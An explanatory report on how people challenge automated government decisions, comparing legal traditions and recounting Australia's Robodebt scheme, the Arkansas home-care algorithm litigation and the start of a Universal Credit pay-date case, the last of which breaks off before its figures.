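# Contesting Automated Government Decisions in Different Legal Traditions

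## How people challenge official decisions, and what software changes

Governments in many countries use software to refuse benefits, claim debts, issue fines and select people for investigation. An automated decision is one about a person that software makes, or settles in practice, with little or no judgement by an official. Contestability is the person's practical ability to find out about such a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it changed.

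Administrative law governs how public authorities treat people, and most of the rules that apply to automated decisions are older than the software. Wolswinkel (2022), in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, collected reports from 24 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, and found little legislation written specifically for automated decisions. Where there is none, courts apply existing general principles. So a person who gets a bad result from government software usually ends up in the same offices and courtrooms as someone who gets one from a clerk.

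### One refusal in four kinds of system

A team of comparative lawyers invented a case about a restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, based on a real Dutch dispute, and asked experts on ten countries and the European Union what she could do. Conticelli (2026) sets out the case in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*. The government offers a bonus to restaurants that lost income during the COVID pandemic, and Mrs Ratatouille applies on an online platform. She then sees a message that she is not eligible. It gives no reasons, and the platform accepts no corrections and no second application. When she contacts the office, officials tell her that the message was a formal refusal.

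Suppose first that Mrs Ratatouille lives in a common-law country, one whose legal tradition comes from England and relies heavily on judges' past rulings. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) lists four routes for the United Kingdom: internal review, appeal to a tribunal, judicial review in the courts and a complaint to an ombudsman. In an internal review, the authority looks at its own decision again. A tribunal is an independent body, less formal than a court, and it can often carry out merits review, in which it re-examines the facts and can substitute a different decision. If Mrs Ratatouille proves that she met the conditions, a tribunal with that power can award the bonus. But she can go to a tribunal only if Parliament has provided an appeal for this kind of decision, and an emergency grant scheme may well lack one.

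That would leave her with judicial review, in which a court checks whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice, gives the main grounds: the authority followed a flawed procedure, went beyond its legal powers, or reached a result outside the range of reasonable responses. If a claimant wins, the court usually strikes down the refusal and sends the application back to the authority, which may refuse it again if it does so lawfully. The ombudsman investigates bad administration and recommends remedies such as an apology or compensation, but normally cannot overturn the decision.

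The lack of reasons helps her less in England than one might expect. Conticelli notes that UK authorities have no absolute duty to give reasons, that is, to state the facts and rules on which a decision rests. Judges require reasons where fairness calls for them.

Many civil-law countries in continental Europe, which rely more on written codes, have separate administrative courts. Mrs Ratatouille would often object to the authority first, as in the Netherlands, and then go to the administrative court. There she would usually bring an annulment action, which asks the court to cancel an official decision. In these countries, the lack of reasons in her on-screen refusal is a serious defect in itself. According to *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026), nearly all the legal systems in the project would treat a refusal without reasons as unlawful. They differ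 on whether the authority can add reasons later. English law, and to some extent American law, allows this once the case is in court, although the line between clarifying old reasons and inventing new ones is blurred. Italian or Spanish judges would generally still annul the refusal, because they assess it as it stood on the day the authority issued it.

Annulling a refusal does not by itself grant the benefit, so German law lets a claimant ask the court to order the authority to grant it. The court can do so when the decision is "bound", meaning that the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known. Where officials have discretion to choose between outcomes, the court will usually tell them to decide again.

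Japan modelled much of its administrative law on Germany's from the late nineteenth century, and South Korea and Taiwan drew on both. The project covered none of the three, but Mrs Ratatouille's path there is clear in outline. She would have to show that the authority had issued a "disposition", the local counterpart of the German administrative act, which is a concrete official measure that settles a person's rights. She could then bring an administrative appeal within the executive branch, where the reviewers may consider whether the refusal was improper as well as whether it was unlawful. She could sue to revoke the refusal after that appeal or, in many cases, instead of it, but the judges would consider only whether it was lawful. China has comparable statutes. Conticelli reports that she could turn to the superior administrative body under the Administrative Reconsideration Law or to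 a court under the Administrative Litigation Law.

The Gulf systems have a different origin. Egypt created its Council of State, the country's administrative judiciary, in 1946 on French lines, and Egyptian law and jurists then shaped administrative justice in several Gulf states. A claimant there typically begins with a grievance, a complaint to the authority that made the decision, which the law often requires before any lawsuit. The claimant then brings an annulment action on grounds familiar in French law: the official lacked the power, ignored a required form, broke the law or used the power for the wrong purpose. A court would probably hear a challenge to a refused bonus, but legislators have closed certain subjects to the courts altogether. The best known are "acts of sovereignty", a category with French roots, and some states also exclude matters such as nationality.

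These four groups are useful mainly for orientation. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, reports that an earlier European research project found the divide between common law and civil law of little use in describing how administrative law developed. Mrs Ratatouille's case fits that finding, because experts from both traditions thought she could challenge the refusal. Her chances of getting the bonus depend more on which body hears her case and what that body may order.

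### Where software breaks the routine

All these routes assume that somebody made a decision and can account for it. Sales points out that English public law grew up around individual human officials who had to explain themselves to the courts. When software replaces the official, it can be unclear whether there is a decision to challenge. In the Dutch dispute behind Mrs Ratatouille's story, the authority in Amsterdam at first denied that the refusal on the digital form was a decision, and the applicant needed the Amsterdam District Court to rule that it was. By contrast, Hubková (2024), in *EU administrative decision-making delegated to machines*, recounts that the Federal Court of Australia held in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because producing it had involved no "mental process of reaching a conclusion". The taxpayer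 wanted to hold the tax office to the letter, but the same reasoning could leave a person who wants to challenge a letter with nothing to appeal against.

Public authorities remain legally responsible for automated decisions. Ferrari Zumbini found that legal systems attribute these decisions to the authority that used the program, and Austria requires an authorised official to approve written decisions. But no person weighs the individual case any more. In Ferrari Zumbini's example of a hospital waiting list run by software, the authority must decide how much age counts against severity of illness before any patient applies, rather than while reviewing a patient's file, as before. The person who makes that choice may be a contractor's technician.

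*Administrative law and the machines of government* (Cobbe, 2019) was an early attempt to work out how English courts should review public decisions that rely on machine learning, and it tests them against long-standing doctrines. One doctrine forbids an authority to hand over a power that Parliament gave it. As Wolswinkel summarises the argument, which other scholars share, full automation comes close to doing that. To stay within the law, officials must be able to show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data, so a token signature would not be enough. Another doctrine forbids "fettering", the use of a rigid rule where the law calls for case-by-case judgement. Cobbe sees some room for automation here, since judges increasingly accept that a consistently applied policy is good administration, provided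 the authority makes exceptions for unusual cases. The authority remains responsible even if it hires a private company to build the system.

This test has a weakness because it relies on a person, and people tend to defer to a computer's output, which psychologists call automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, observe that many government systems are only partly automated and keep a "human in the loop", which is where the bias occurs. The records may look the same whether an official checked each result or simply approved them all.

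Software can also produce a decision without giving reasons for it. Sales warns that officials themselves may be unable to explain a result from an opaque system, yet British authorities owe the court a duty of candour, which requires them to hand over the material that shows how they reached a decision. Publishing everything does not solve the problem. Ferrari Zumbini argues that complete technical documentation can overwhelm people with material they cannot read. The Austrian expert in the project similarly said that proper reasons have to make clear which factors led to the refusal, and that a person may not need the source code to understand them.

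When a program misapplies a rule, the error affects everyone who meets the same condition, whereas a clerk's misreading affects only the cases that clerk handles. This happened in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised hundreds of thousands of welfare debts by an unlawful method. Sales stresses that software can also apply rules consistently and leave a good audit trail. An authority that studies its logs could find a mistake and correct it for everyone at once. But an ordinary appeal concerns one person's result, and the authority can pay that person without changing the program. This is why systemic challenges, which are cases against the scheme or the software itself, are important.

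Finally, the person may have to disprove a computer record. Mrs Ratatouille cannot tell whether the cause was her own typing slip, a wrong entry in a government database or an error in the program. In Estonia that might not matter much. Nyman-Metcalf, in *Case 1 Denial of a Bonus* (2026), thinks Mrs Ratatouille could present the facts supporting her claim in court and have the case heard whether a person or an algorithm had refused her. Elsewhere a computer record can carry great weight. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls shown by its faulty Horizon accounting system, at a time when English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. In those criminal trials the prosecution had the burden of proof, whereas a person who claims a benefit normally has to prove entitlement and so starts from a worse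 position.

### Fixed rules, learned models and risk scores

How hard the record is to disprove depends partly on the kind of program. The simplest kind follows fixed "if A, then B" rules that people wrote in advance. Sales gives the example of a program that checks whether pensioners qualify for help with electricity bills. When such a program goes wrong, the fault lies in the data or in the rule, and a lawyer who obtains the rule can compare it with the statute.

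Hubková explains that the developers of a learned model instead supply examples, such as past decisions, and the system derives its own method from the patterns in them. There may be no written rule to compare with the statute, and even specialists can struggle to reconstruct why a particular application failed.

In almost all the systems that Conticelli compares, the experts did not think that Mrs Ratatouille's rights would depend on the type of algorithm. That seems right in principle, since she is owed reasons either way, but the type matters a great deal for proof. She can argue from a fixed rule to her own case, whereas Ferrari Zumbini suggests that with a learned model the authority and the court must work backwards from results, and that sometimes they can tell something is wrong only from the pattern across many decisions. A single claimant rarely has access to that pattern.

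A risk score is a computed estimate of how likely a person is to break rules or commit fraud, used to choose whom to investigate. Either fixed rules or a learned model can generate one. Because the score does not itself deny anyone anything, the person scored may receive only a letter from an investigator and never learn what prompted it. The Dutch system SyRI, which a court stopped in 2020, was used to select people for investigation in this way. Data protection law does not easily cover such tools, because Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an official still takes the formal decision. Wolswinkel calls the distinction between tools that make decisions and tools that support them somewhat artificial, because officials short of time or expertise may treat a supporting tool's output as final.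 The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it.

### Five questions for every case

Formal legal rights are a poor guide to what a person can achieve by challenging a decision, so it helps to ask the same practical questions about every scheme.

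1. Did the person know software was used? France obliges public bodies to tell people when they base an individual decision on automated processing. In Britain much of the knowledge comes from outside government: according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*, a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had recorded 55 government tools in 2025.

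2. Could they get the reasons? A general description of the system is a start. To mount a challenge, a person needs to know which facts and which rule produced this particular result.

3. Could they reach an independent reviewer? Independence from the authority is the minimum, and the reviewer also has to be able to follow the evidence. Alshehri found that British review bodies face a lack of transparency, gaps in regulation and a shortage of their own expertise.

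4. Could the reviewer change the result? This depends on human override, the power of an official or reviewer to replace the program's result. If a court only cancels a refusal, and the authority runs the same application through the same program, the claimant may win the case and receive an identical refusal.

5. Was the error then corrected for everyone else? Most people never appeal. Much turns on whether an organisation or group may sue on behalf of all those affected, and De Bellis (2026), in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, found that legal systems differ significantly on that. Where nobody may, the correction depends on the authority's willingness to reopen cases that no one has brought to it.

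## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments. Officials treated an estimate drawn from yearly tax records as proof that a person had been overpaid, and left that person to disprove it. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, operated the scheme, while the Department of Social Services handled policy and law. After pilots in 2015, the scheme went fully online in September 2016, and it lasted about four years in one form or another. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) counts 794,000 debts, none with a proper legal basis, against 526,000 people.

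Formally, these people had almost every route described in the previous section: internal review, a free tribunal with merits review, an ombudsman and the courts. Some people tried each of them, and many won, but the scheme continued. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents, later found out why the challenges had not stopped it.

### How averaging produced debts

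Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. The Social Security Act 1991 ties the payment to what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they have no work. The tax office, by contrast, holds the annual totals that employers report.

The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described how the scheme worked in the overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Software compared the tax office's income figure with what the person had reported to Centrelink. If they differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain. If the person did not answer, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the income evenly across the period the employer had stated, which was often the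 whole financial year. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money back, usually with a 10 per cent penalty.

A simplified example shows the error. A woman earns A$13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights and shows A$500 in each. Suppose that the first A$150 a fortnight does not affect the benefit, and that every dollar above it cuts the benefit by 50 cents. (These thresholds are illustrative. The real ones depended on the payment and the year.) The calculation is then:

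- Income above the free amount: A$500 − A$150 = A$350
- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: A$350 × 0.5 = A$175
- Supposed debt: A$175 × 13 = A$2,275

She owes nothing, and with the penalty the department asks her for A$2,502.50.

If the employer had recorded the 13 fortnights she worked, the same calculation would have assigned A$1,000 to each of them and nothing to the rest, and she would have had no debt. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year. Averaging is reliable only if a person's pay is steady throughout the period, and Carney points out that the departments already held data showing that many recipients' pay varied.

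For years, officials had used tax records only as a starting point for finding overpayments. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made employers supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt the department sent 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find the records themselves, sometimes for periods five years back. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

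The pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Many had moved house or no longer checked their Centrelink accounts, so most cases would predictably end in averaging. By 27 January 2017 the online system had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through it.

This was a fixed rule that anyone could have checked against the Act, but recipients did not have it, and their debt notices did not explain the calculation. According to Carney, even the barrister and legal aid solicitors who eventually challenged the scheme in the Federal Court did not know the details of its method.

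The government knew by late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation, because the Department of Social Services' own lawyers had warned of this. On 25 March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the two departments prepared the proposal.

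### Internal review

According to Carney, internal review during Robodebt had two rounds. The original decision-maker reconsidered the decision, and then an authorised review officer did. Only the second round was legally required, and the department had added the first. The department also gave itself 49 days to complete a review and often took longer.

Internal review worked for some people, after a good deal of stress, because a person with payslips could get a debt corrected. It could not change the averaging method itself, because the reviewers worked for a department that regarded averaging as correct. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the royal commission she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling against the scheme. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report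 Excerpts* includes a Centrelink worker's complaint that front-line officers could not check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. The department called the worker's claims incorrect, then introduced a manual check.

Nobody knows how many people lost at this stage or gave up, because the department did not label Robodebt cases in its files. When the royal commission wanted to count the cases that had reached the tribunal, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly incomes. They could not do the same for internal reviews.

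People also faced an obstacle between internal review and the tribunal. They could appeal only against a formal decision, and Carney describes a deliberate practice of refusing to make one, or delaying it when people pressed. Without a formal decision, they could only keep arguing with Centrelink or give up.

### The tribunal

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal got the law right early. Carney, a tribunal member and law professor, issued a ruling against averaging on 8 March 2017, six months after the full launch, and four more that year. He reasoned that an average cannot show what a person earned in a particular fortnight, so on its own it cannot prove a debt.

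Counts of the tribunal's rulings against the scheme vary. Carney gives about 210 first-tier decisions that held the scheme unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, drawing on the royal commission's report, gives 431 cases in which the tribunal did not accept debts calculated by averaging and 114 in which it did. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible after the change of government, put the first figure at 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The larger totals probably include decisions that rejected the evidence in one person's case without rejecting averaging itself. Holmes found that the 114 decisions accepting the debts had not considered the decisive legal provisions.

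The department complied with each ruling by recalculating that person's debt from other evidence, but it went on averaging everyone else's income. This ignored the law, which required the head of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to tribunal decisions. It also ignored an agreement between the two departments that cases raising a significant point of law should go to Social Services to consider an appeal.

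The department had reason to avoid appealing its losses at the tribunal's first tier, where hearings were private and rulings were not published. At the second tier both would have been public, and a defeat would have been hard to confine to one claimant. So the government appealed none of the first-tier rulings against it, and Holmes concluded that this was deliberate. The claimants who won had no reason to appeal either, because they no longer owed the debts. Hundreds of people won the same argument separately, and none of them could cite the others' cases.

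The tribunal had full power to change the result, but this was of little use to most people because so few debts reached it. Carney calculates that one in every 2,000 Robodebt debts did. On the higher count of 545 cases, it would be about one in 1,450. To get there, people had to understand that something was wrong with a calculation nobody had shown them, go through two internal reviews and be confident enough to face a tribunal.

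The rulings did indirectly lead Social Services to seek outside legal advice. Carney's term at the tribunal ended in September 2017 and the government did not renew it, though Holmes did not find enough evidence to infer that the aim was to prevent scrutiny. In 2018 Carney published an article setting out the legal objections, and another tribunal member relied on it in a ruling that year. Together, the article and that ruling finally led Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In a draft that arrived in August 2018, the firm advised that the law did not permit the averaging. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

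### The Ombudsman

By January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people with plainly wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation without waiting for a formal complaint. This was the best early chance to stop the scheme, because the Ombudsman could examine the whole system and demand documents, and was already asking whether income averaging was lawful.

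The departments deceived the Ombudsman. Social Services first gave him a new legal advice, written in 2017, which said that officials could use averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law. It withheld the 2014 advice that said otherwise. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. The plan had included that opportunity from the beginning.

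In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported numerous practical problems but concluded that the program's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". This remedy did more harm than good, because ministers then quoted the report to journalists, opposition politicians, academics and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was sound. When the Ombudsman's office asked again in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, officials deflected the question with much the same assurances, and Human Services persuaded the office not to mention legality in a 2019 report.

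In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people whom the royal commission had referred to it, including Scott Morrison, who approved development of the proposal as minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because key statements from its investigation would have been inadmissible in a criminal court.

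The deception does not fully excuse the Ombudsman's office. Holmes noted that the explanation it accepted was weak on its face, and Carney points to the commission's finding that the office had strong powers and did not use them.

### Masterton and Amato

In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sought judicial review in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. Their cases were the first that could have led to a public ruling from a judge.

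Masterton's case came first. In March 2019 the government's own solicitors advised that averaging could not establish that she owed anything, because her income had varied and no provision allowed officials to treat it as constant. Human Services recalculated her debt using other evidence, reduced it to zero and hoped the case would end there, rather than defend its method and obtain a ruling. The same tactic had worked at the tribunal. Judicial review usually needs a live dispute, so the government can often end a case by cancelling the claimant's debt.

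This time the department also took its solicitors' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not support a debt unless other evidence showed a steady income over matching periods. The government then settled Amato's case. On 19 November the minister announced that officials would no longer raise debts solely on averaged data, and on 27 November the Federal Court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

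The court never heard a full argument about Robodebt because the government conceded first. The declaration recorded that concession, but it was still useful because, unlike several hundred tribunal rulings, it was public, carried a judge's authority, and addressed the method as well as one woman's debt.

### Refunds and compensation

Neither case required the government to repay anyone else. That took *Prygodicz*, a class action (a single lawsuit on behalf of a large group) that recipients began on the day of the minister's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on one of the main claims, unjust enrichment, which is a claim to recover money the other side has no right to keep. The government then announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Repayments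 and cancelled debts together came to A$1.751 billion.

The parties settled the rest of the claim in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The government shared the A$112 million settlement among around 400,000 people in late 2022. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, more than half received less than A$300 and a quarter less than A$50.

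The matter would probably have ended there if Labor had not won the May 2022 election after promising a royal commission. The commission heard 115 witnesses, obtained more than 958,000 documents and reported on 7 July 2023. Much of what it published was new to the people who had brought the class action. In September 2024 they appealed against their own settlement, according to the blog North Coast Voices. They now alleged misfeasance in public office, claiming that officials had known the scheme was unlawful and had gone ahead anyway.

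The government settled that too, agreeing in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Parliament then passed an Act so that the compensation would not reduce recipients' benefits. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Australian legislation, the Act received royal assent on 18 September 2026 and excludes the payments from social security income tests.

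The second payment is more than four times the first, largely because the claimants could prove more. The court cases put an end to the debts, but the litigation finished before a trial could make public the evidence of who had known what. That evidence came from a commission of inquiry, which only a government can set up and no claimant could have demanded.

### How well did the courts work?

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that Robodebt ended only after the Federal Court had found it unlawful. The government that commissioned the inquiry thus came close to saying that the tribunal and the Ombudsman failed and the courts worked, though that conclusion may be too simple.

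The dates partly support this. About eight months passed between the solicitors' warning in the Masterton case and the minister's announcement, which is quick for litigation against a government. The threat of a hearing also forced the government to look for a legal basis for the debts, which no other remedy had done. Officials had been able to mislead the Ombudsman and leave the Clayton Utz draft unfinished, but now a judge was going to ask for the legal basis, and the government's own lawyers could not find one.

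But the announcement came three years and two months after the full launch, and two years and eight months after Carney's first tribunal ruling. The argument that ended the scheme in 2019 had already won at the tribunal in 2017. Meanwhile, the department kept raising debts, withholding money from people's current benefits, sending in debt collectors and taking tax refunds. Anyone who received a debt in late 2016 and waited for the second settlement waited nearly ten years.

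Australian courts have acted faster in the past. Carney recalls *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 High Court case about a government policy of withholding unemployment payments over the summer. It took a few months, before most of the present system of tribunals and ombudsmen existed. A quick ruling requires a person with a suitable case, a lawyer and the stamina to refuse when the department offers to drop the debt. Nobody with all three had reached a judge before 2019.

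Carney's more serious objection is that the courts could act only because Robodebt was unlawful. If Parliament had authorised averaging, or if a future program had sound legal authority but worked badly, Carney doubts that anything short of a change of government would have ended the scheme under the rules at the time. This seems right, but authorising averaging would have meant publicly changing entitlements retrospectively, and Holmes thought that Parliament and the public would have resisted. The need for a legal basis is therefore itself a protection, provided that somebody enforces it before the debt letters are sent.

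The courts were a last resort. They stopped the scheme, which might otherwise have run for years more, but they acted late. Their decision rested on a legal defect that the government's lawyers had identified in 2014 and that the next scheme may not have.

### What Australia has changed since

The government closed several of these gaps. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one. It can publish anonymised reasons in important cases and send significant questions to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account. It can also report systemic problems to ministers, department heads and the Administrative Review Council, a revived oversight body. Agencies have three months to tell the council what they have done in response. A 2025 Act requires officials to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

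These powers address officials' hiding of the tribunal's rulings, though their success depends on how the tribunal uses them. Carney reports that the tribunal had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July 2025. It had finalised 4,358 such cases by the end of June, so it had published roughly one in 40. Second-tier hearings in these cases, which used to be public, are now private.

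Two episodes give some idea of how well the new arrangements work. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal found that officials had been assigning a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly, and the new tribunal made this its first referral of a systemic problem, although the council declined to open an inquiry. In the second, less encouraging episode, an automated system that penalised unemployed people for missing appointments or other requirements had, since April 2022, been cancelling payments in ways that did not match the legislation. The tribunal neither detected nor referred the problem. The department paused the cancellations itself, which Carney calls very belated.

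Carney concludes that the reforms have largely restored justice for individuals who appeal but have done much less about errors on a mass scale. The main reason is the one-in-2,000 figure, since a tribunal can report only the problems that reach it.

### The missing law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains two recommendations about automation in general, which have produced the fewest results. In Recommendation 17.1, the commission asked the government to consider legislation that would create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain in plain language how the process works, and agencies should make their "business rules and algorithms" available so that independent experts can examine them.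 In Recommendation 17.2, the commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, both technically and for fairness, bias and ease of use.

These recommendations were easy to accept because they used the wording "should consider". In November 2023 the Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, fully or in principle. It rejected the commission's final, unnumbered recommendation, which was to repeal the rule that exempts Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. The exemption matters for automation because the awkward facts about Robodebt were in Cabinet papers, and a future government could keep the method of another scheme there too.

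A year later the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on automated decisions, which received more than 40 submissions. Carney criticises the paper for neglecting monitoring and enforcement, and for asking how to balance transparency against the protection of sensitive business information. Carney argues that recommendation 17.1 left no room for such balancing in welfare: if a supplier will not let the public see how its program works, the government should build its own. Carney accepts that this would cost more. A stronger objection is that disclosing fraud-detection rules may help fraudsters, but it has little force for a program like Robodebt, which calculated debts, because nobody could have exploited knowing that the department divided income by 26.

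Agencies have meanwhile been slow to disclose even that they use such programs. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's office published a study of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that only four said they did so, and none had published guidelines or policies on it. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require privacy policies to mention computer programs that make, or substantially contribute to, significant decisions about people. This may tell people that a program exists, but it will not tell them how the program reached their result.

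In July 2026 the government tasked the Attorney-General with developing a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. It said the decisions should be fair, accurate and transparent, but did not set out the rules or say which body would enforce them. Carney sees too little detail in the plan for real optimism. In the same period the government was expanding automation elsewhere, with a disability insurance bill that would let computers make some decisions involving discretion. A scoring tool for aged care had also become the subject of a political dispute.

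Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a more definite proposal on 7 September 2026. Her page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) states the aim as a single standard for the whole of government, with openness about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating and, with some exceptions, could not automate judgements that involve discretion. They would have to notify people of automated decisions and explain them meaningfully. A public register would list the systems, and the Ombudsman would gain the power to review and audit them.

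In Robodebt, the duty to explain would probably have mattered most. A letter explaining that yearly income had been divided by 26 would have shown hundreds of thousands of people what had gone wrong, including those who never thought of appealing. The duty to assess risks might have achieved less, since the departments had legal warnings in 2014 and bypassed them. Making the Ombudsman the auditor would largely meet recommendation 17.2. But officials misled the Ombudsman's office in 2017, so effective auditing would depend heavily on the 2025 duty to assist the office and on its willingness to use its powers.

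The bill's prospects are poor. It needs government support to pass the House of Representatives, and OPAX records no vote on it and no progress since the day it was introduced. Of the five other bills OPAX lists under Chaney's name, four have dropped off the House's agenda without becoming law. At the end of 2026, Australia has a promised framework and an independent member's bill but no general law on automated decisions, more than three years after the commission asked for one.

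## Programs no official can override: Arkansas, Britain and Australia

A tribunal member who disagreed with a Robodebt debt could set it aside. Under other programs in Arkansas, Britain and Australia, a nurse, benefits officer or aged-care assessor may see that a figure is wrong for the person concerned but have no legal power to change it. An appeal then achieves little, because a reviewer who must apply the same rule to the same facts will reach the same result.

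### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid is the American public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, which the states run under federal supervision. Arkansas uses it to pay for attendant care, or help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing, for people with severe disabilities. For about 17 years, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2017), nurses used their own judgement to set each person's weekly hours, commonly up to 56. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced that judgement with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. The department still assessed each person, but the algorithm used the answers to place them in a tier with a fixed number of hours.

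Seven recipients sued in January 2017. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they alleged that the change had cut attendant-care hours by an average of 43 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of care a day to about four and a half. Later that year the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reducing the claimants' hours. It also ruled that they could sue without first going through the department's own appeals. This mattered because they were challenging the method, and an internal appeal would probably have examined one person's tier.

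The claimants won on a narrow ground. The department had to tell the public about a new rule before adopting it, and they argued that its notice in late 2015 had not specifically disclosed the new method. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen agreed that the notice was inadequate. He barred the department from using the algorithm until it announced rules for it under state law (Associated Press, 2018). The claimants therefore did not have to prove that the algorithm misjudged people's needs. But the ruling did not settle whether the hours were adequate or whether a nurse should be able to depart from them, and the department could repair the defect by adopting the same rule again with adequate notice.

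The department tried to do so within days, with an emergency rule that needed no public notice. Griffen issued a second order to stop, in a scheme that served about 8,800 people (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018). He then suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt of court. The department could not simply go back to relying on nurses' judgement, because federal Medicaid officials had told it in an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that "the State may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that the federal agency had approved the 2016 scheme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Restoring the nurses' judgement therefore needed federal consent, which an Arkansas judge could not give.

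The department also submitted the algorithm to the legislature's review of new rules. Disabled people testified that their hours had fallen to inadequate levels, and the public health committees of both houses recommended against approval. A subcommittee cleared the rule anyway, though its chairman, Kim Hammer, said it was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department said it hoped to start a new system the following year and was considering more flexibility in awarding hours under it. In April 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, because it read Griffen's order as allowing an emergency rule.

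The lawsuit protected people's hours for a time and forced the state to defend publicly a method it had introduced almost unnoticed. But the prospect of more flexibility came at least as much from the testimony and the legislators' discomfort as from the judgment, which had never required it.

### Universal Credit's two pay packets

The Arkansas department had skipped a step, whereas in Britain the software applied the regulations correctly and the regulations themselves produced the bad result. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes, whether or not they work. A program calculates it for one-month "assessment periods", counted from the date of the claim. The program takes the wages that the employer reported to the tax authority during the period and subtracts a work allowance, the amount that some claimants, such as parents, may earn before their benefit is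 reduced. It then cuts the person's maximum award by a fixed share of the remaining wages. That share was 63 per cent at the time of this case and has been 55 per cent since November 2021.

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. She had claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. In 2018, her February wages arrived on 28 February, and her March wages arrived on 29 March because the month ended on the Easter weekend. Both payments fell in the period from 28 February to 30 March, and the next period had none.

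Her maximum award was about £950 and the work allowance at the time was £192, which gives roughly these figures:

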